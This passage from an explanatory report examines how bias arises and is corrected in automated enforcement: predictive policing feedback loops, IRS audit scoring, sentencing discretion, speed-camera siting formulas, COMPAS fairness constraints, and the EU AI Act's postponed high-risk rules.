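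The loop is also much weaker for crimes that victims report. Suppose residents of each area report 20 burglaries, in addition to the offenses police find. The totals are then 26 and 24, so the software recommends 52 checks in Northside and 48 in Southside. The next totals are 25.2 and 24.8, and the split soon becomes almost even. The loop affects drug offenses, which police mostly find themselves, much more than burglary, unless people in one area are more willing than people in the other to call the police.

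The early evidence came from simulations. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published predictive policing algorithm to drug records from Oakland and found that it would have sent officers mainly to Black and low-income areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Nobody had deployed the software that way. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles from 2011 to 2013, a team that included developers of the software compared its forecasts with those of human crime analysts. A 2018 paper on the arrests from that trial found no significant difference in racial mix between the two methods, but this doesn't rule out a feedback loop, since the analysts may have relied on the same skewed records.

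Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020, but place-based forecasting has continued elsewhere. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive policing, most often to forecast where crime would happen. Since that month, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling, but the ban doesn't cover place-based forecasts.

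A similar loop may exist in tax audits. GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, found in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that when a taxpayer doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS closes the case as though it had found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns from each of two groups, and 50 in each group contain errors. If five people with correct returns in the first group and 15 in the second never reply, the IRS would record 55 errors in the first group and 65 in the second. Because it plans new audits partly from past results, it could then audit more people in the second group.

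GAO warned that this could happen but did not measure whether it had. It advised the IRS to exclude these cases when calculating its success rate. The agency agreed, but GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open in January 2025. GAO also found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores varied by sex and had not changed since 2001.

These loops start when an agency chooses to measure success by what its own checks find. Washington's transportation officials did this when they relied mainly on ticket counts to decide whether to move a camera. Chicago's ranking largely avoids the problem because it relies on crashes, which happen and are recorded whether or not a camera is nearby.

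## Is bias easier to find and correct once it is built into a rule?

Bias is usually easier to find in a rule than in an officer's judgment, because investigators can examine the rule's formula, threshold or training data. Correcting bias has proved harder than finding it. In Chicago, at the IRS and among British police, officials learned of a disparity and then left it in place, brought it back or could not show that they had removed it.

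### Sentencing guidelines and plea bargains

Research on criminal sentencing has an older version of the idea that bias moves when someone tries to remove it. Scholars call it the hydraulic displacement of discretion, because discretion limited in one place grows in another, as water pushed down in one place rises elsewhere. If legislators limit judges' freedom to choose sentences, prosecutors gain power because the charge now largely determines the sentence. They can drop or reduce a charge in exchange for a guilty plea, and may offer such deals more readily to some defendants than to others.

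Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, complained that most researchers assumed, without checking, that limiting judges' discretion shifts it to prosecutors. Minnesota was a good place to test this because its 1980 guidelines told judges to consider only the severity of the offense and the offender's criminal record, but placed no limits on prosecutors.

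Miethe compared 1,273 people convicted of felonies in 1978 with 1,369 from about the first 18 months under the guidelines and 1,738 from the following year, all in the same eight counties. For each period, Miethe estimated how much the first charge and the chance of a plea concession depended on the offender's race, sex, marital status and employment, after allowing for the facts of the case. If bias had moved from judges to prosecutors when the guidelines limited judges' discretion, those characteristics should have mattered more after 1980.

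On the whole they did not. The share of offenders who got some concession fell from 76% before the guidelines to 65% at first under them, then rose to 75% in the last period. In every period, Black offenders were about as likely as similar white offenders to get a concession. Miethe concluded that displacement is "not inevitable".

The detailed results are mixed. Before the guidelines, unemployed offenders were about as likely as employed ones to get a concession on their sentence, but by the last period they were 11 percentage points less likely. Meanwhile, an extra 17.5-point disadvantage for men who were non-white, single and unemployed disappeared. The data also covered only people convicted of felonies, so they would leave out any defendant whose charge a prosecutor reduced to a misdemeanor before conviction.

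Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether strict sentencing guidelines for judges give prosecutors more power. Plea bargains changed sentences more in King County, Washington, which has strict guidelines, than in Maryland counties, which suggests that strict guidelines do. In Washington, DC, plea bargaining changed somewhat after the city adopted guidelines, but most of the changes were not statistically significant. Vance and Oleson, in *Displaced Discretion*, attribute the shortage of such research to a lack of data about what prosecutors do before conviction.

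Miethe thought prosecutors held back partly because they work with judges and defense lawyers every day and share ideas with them about fair penalties. Someone who sets a speed threshold or designs a risk score doesn't negotiate with a defense lawyer, so Minnesota's experience may be too optimistic a guide to automated enforcement.

### From officials to designers

Automation can also turn many small decisions into one large one. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrat" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial freedom in how they treat them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) starts from this concept and argues that in large agencies this freedom was passing to the lawyers and software designers who turn legislation into code.

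One example is the Dutch student grant system. Officials once had so much freedom that the head of the department, seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After 1986 a computer calculated the awards from a form, so details such as how a student arrived no longer affected them.

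Speeding is another example. Until 1990, a Dutch officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce or drop the fine, and a judge could review the case. The government then introduced fixed administrative fines, which a central agency sent out from camera data without anyone having to look at the case. A driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing might have paid less under the old system, but the law did not allow this under the new one. At first, the penalty notice did not give the agency's telephone number.

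Bovens and Zouridis accept that officials' personal biases can hardly affect cases handled this way. They worry that designers make policy when they choose definitions and settle vague terms, without the supervision that had developed for officials. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that legislators review such systems before agencies introduce them, that auditors inspect them, and that the public be able to read the decision rules. For drivers affected by a missing sign, they proposed hardship clauses, which let a person make an exception. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the idea to organizations that use data science to decide where to intervene.

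A hardship clause gives some discretion back to individual officials, which leaves some room for bias. Chicago's hearings carry the same risk on a small scale.

### Running the rule again

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) makes the best-known argument that bias can be easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a person. People accused of discrimination can give an innocent reason for what they did, and may even believe it. The designers of an algorithm have to choose what it predicts, which inputs it can use and which past cases it learns from. If the law makes them keep records of those choices, an investigator can change one of them, run the program again and see who is treated differently.

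A camera siting formula shows how this works. Suppose a city has one camera and two eligible zones. Zone A had 40 crashes, 2 of them serious, and zone B had 20 crashes, 6 of them serious. The city ranks zones by

score = all crashes + w × serious crashes

where w is the extra weight on serious crashes. If w is 1, zone A scores 42 and zone B scores 26, so A gets the camera. If w is 10, the scores are 60 and 80, and B gets it. The choice flips at w = 5. Anyone with the formula and the crash records can work this out, and can check who lives near each zone.

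Sutton and Tilahun could not check Chicago's camera placement formula for bias because they did not know how the city counted and weighted crashes. Even with the formula, an investigator would learn how a weight affects camera placement but not why officials chose it, and officials' motives are as hard to see as a police officer's.

The strongest evidence that bias is easier to find and correct in a rule comes from tax audits. When Elzayn and colleagues ranked the same tax returns by different goals, the racial gap reversed. Nobody can rerun a police officer's decisions with a different goal. Goncalves and Mello could only infer Florida officers' bias, and they needed two million tickets to do so. But the tax researchers had confidential data that few outsiders can get.

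### What a rule learns from the past

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson is less hopeful about what an audit can achieve. The paper examines criminal risk assessment, in which courts and police use software to estimate who will be arrested again. Any prediction, by a person or a program, assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will rate Black people as riskier.

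Critics of these tools usually want designers to remove inputs that correlate with race, or to adjust the scores until they are equal across groups. Mayson argues that both changes distort the prediction unless designers know how often each group actually offends, which they rarely do. Some critics would return to human judgment, but judges also predict from the past, and they do it less precisely and leave less of a record.

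Mayson therefore agrees with Kleinberg and colleagues that algorithms make inequality visible, but doubts that changing the algorithm will cure it. Mayson would instead change the response to a high score, so that it leads to support more often than detention. Cities could likewise use the crash ranking to choose which streets to rebuild, as well as where to fine drivers.

Biased records do not always bias a model in the expected direction. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, studied data that exist only when a biased person takes some action. Suppose officers search white drivers only on strong suspicion and find contraband on 40 out of 100, but search Black drivers on weaker suspicion and find it on 40 out of 200. A model trained on those searches would estimate a 40% chance of contraband for white drivers and 20% for Black drivers, and would recommend searching more white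 drivers. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". It happens when the model learns from what the searches found, whereas a model that learned whom officers chose to search would reproduce their bias.

Another objection to building choices into rules is that a bad rule affects far more people than a biased officer. The average officer in Goncalves and Mello's data wrote about 1,150 speeding tickets between 2005 and 2015. Chicago issued more than 1.4 million tickets for 6 to 10 mph over the limit in the year it lowered its threshold, over 1,200 times as many. Officers' biases also differ, so a driver stopped by a harsh officer may meet a lenient one next time, but a bad threshold applies on every trip. Correcting a rule also affects everyone at once, as the Missouri ruling against St. Louis's camera ordinance did.

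### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Officials may hesitate to correct a biased model if they expect the correction to cause more mistakes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that it need not. They studied COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that models of its type made the racial bias in their training data worse. They then added fairness constraints, which limit how far a model's predictions can differ between groups. These constraints can make a model look less accurate at predicting rearrest. But if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, rearrest is a poor measure of who commits crimes, and a model that predicts rearrest less well may predict crime just as well or better.

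Requiring a model to give two groups the same average risk can bring it closer to the truth or take it further away, depending on how many people in each group committed crimes. For example, police might arrest 60 people from one group of 1,000 and 30 from another group of 1,000. If 100 people in each group committed crimes, and police caught 60% of the offenders in the first group and 30% in the second, the constraint brings the model closer to the truth. If 120 people in the first group and 60 in the second committed crimes, and police caught half of each, the constraint takes the model further from the truth. The arrest records are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the constraint helps.

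Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. Their results therefore undermine the claim that fairness must reduce accuracy, but they cannot directly show how much a fairness constraint changes accuracy in predicting crime itself.

Where agencies can check results against the truth, correcting a biased rule has sometimes made it more productive and sometimes less. A simulated tax ranking reversed the racial gap and found more money per audit, while a fairer face recognition threshold gave British police fewer leads.

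### Secrecy and the right to sue

The argument for inspecting rules fails if nobody outside the agency can see them. Tax agencies have a reason to keep their scoring rules secret, since people who knew exactly what raised their score could avoid those things and still cheat. That reason hardly applies to camera sites, which drivers can see, or to speed thresholds, which work better when drivers know them.

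Vendors have a commercial reason to keep the workings of their systems secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, although the company treated the way it weighted the factors as a trade secret. A city that buys a camera or scoring system can avoid this problem by requiring in the contract that auditors see the settings, the training data and the rejected cases. Without such a clause, the vendor may have information about the city's enforcement that the city lacks.

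Finding a disparity also doesn't mean anyone can challenge it in court. In US federal courts, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. A ticketed car owner has one, but a hearing officer who dismisses the ticket cannot move the camera. To challenge a siting plan under the Constitution, the owner would have to prove that officials meant to discriminate. Askari and colleagues found that race was not a robust predictor of Chicago's first speed-camera sites, which would make intent very hard to prove there.

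The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over unequal effects under the main federal law against discrimination in federally funded programs. But the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue local governments over methods that have a discriminatory effect. Residents of a dangerous street that the city passed over are in a weaker position because they have no ticket to contest.

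### What officials did with the evidence

| System | What officials learned | What they did | What happened to the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago cameras | Majority-Black ZIP codes received the most tickets | Lowered the speeding threshold and later offered debt relief | It persisted after the threshold changed |
| IRS audits | Black taxpayers faced at least 2.9 times as many audits as others | Cut audits of credit claimants and introduced a new scoring model | Unknown |
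| UK police face searches | Wrong matches were more common for some groups | Raised the threshold, then reversed the change a month later | It shrank until the reversal |
| Amsterdam welfare checks | The model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants more often | Changed the weights in the training data | It almost vanished in testing, then a pilot showed bias the other way |

In all four cases, somebody measured the disparity well enough to act on it. In three of them, a fairer rule would have meant a loss. Chicago would have collected less in fines, the police would have had fewer leads, and the IRS would have done fewer cheap audits. Officials in Amsterdam were willing to accept a loss, but their correction didn't hold up on new applicants.

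Audits have worked better against plain errors than against disparities. The 2014 audit of Chicago's red-light tickets, for example, led to refunds. Officials can tell from an invalid ticket whom to repay and how much, but when a disparity is spread over thousands of valid tickets, they must first agree on both.

### Checks on camera programs

When a city publishes its criteria for placing cameras, outsiders can compare its choices with its stated reasons. After the D.C. Auditor criticized where Washington's cameras were, city officials published their criteria and began to give priority to high-injury streets. This is some evidence that an outside audit can change where a city places cameras, but the effect on who gets ticketed is still unknown.

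Some states include equity in their rules for where cameras can go. Connecticut's 2023 camera law requires towns to get state approval for their plans and limits the number of cameras in low-income census tracts. California's AB 645 requires its pilot cities to choose socioeconomically diverse locations. Evidence on whether these rules change who gets ticketed is hard to find. The effect may be small, since the number of cameras near people's homes did not explain Chicago's racial gap in tickets. A limit may also keep cameras off a street where poor residents are being hit by cars. Capping late fees would help ticketed owners in low-income areas without reducing the protection cameras provide.

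Cities could also report tickets per household in each neighborhood and per driver on each road. The first rate shows who bears the cost, and the second helps explain why. If the gap per household widens while the gap per passing driver stays the same, the likely causes are new sites or changes in travel. If the gap per passing driver widens, the city should check its thresholds and reviewers. Cities don't routinely collect the travel data needed to calculate tickets per passing driver, but they could buy it and publish both rates every year, which would also show whether a correction had worked.

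### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these checks compulsory. Developers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in law enforcement, will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Law enforcement and biometric systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

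The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management, so police forces and their suppliers still lack an agreed set of tests for showing that a system complies. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly bought time. People who think the Act demands too little could say the same, since forces can keep using these systems in the meantime without the new duties.

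The Act's coverage is also uneven. Its high-risk list includes software that decides who can get welfare benefits, which would probably cover a system like Amsterdam's. But its preamble says that AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement, so a European version of the IRS's audit software might not be on the list.

Agencies often hold no data on race, so researchers have had to guess it from names and addresses, which has slowed research on both cameras and audits. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as race, to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. One of the 2026 amendments extends this to the agencies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. For systems outside the high-risk list, it allows such checks but does not require them.
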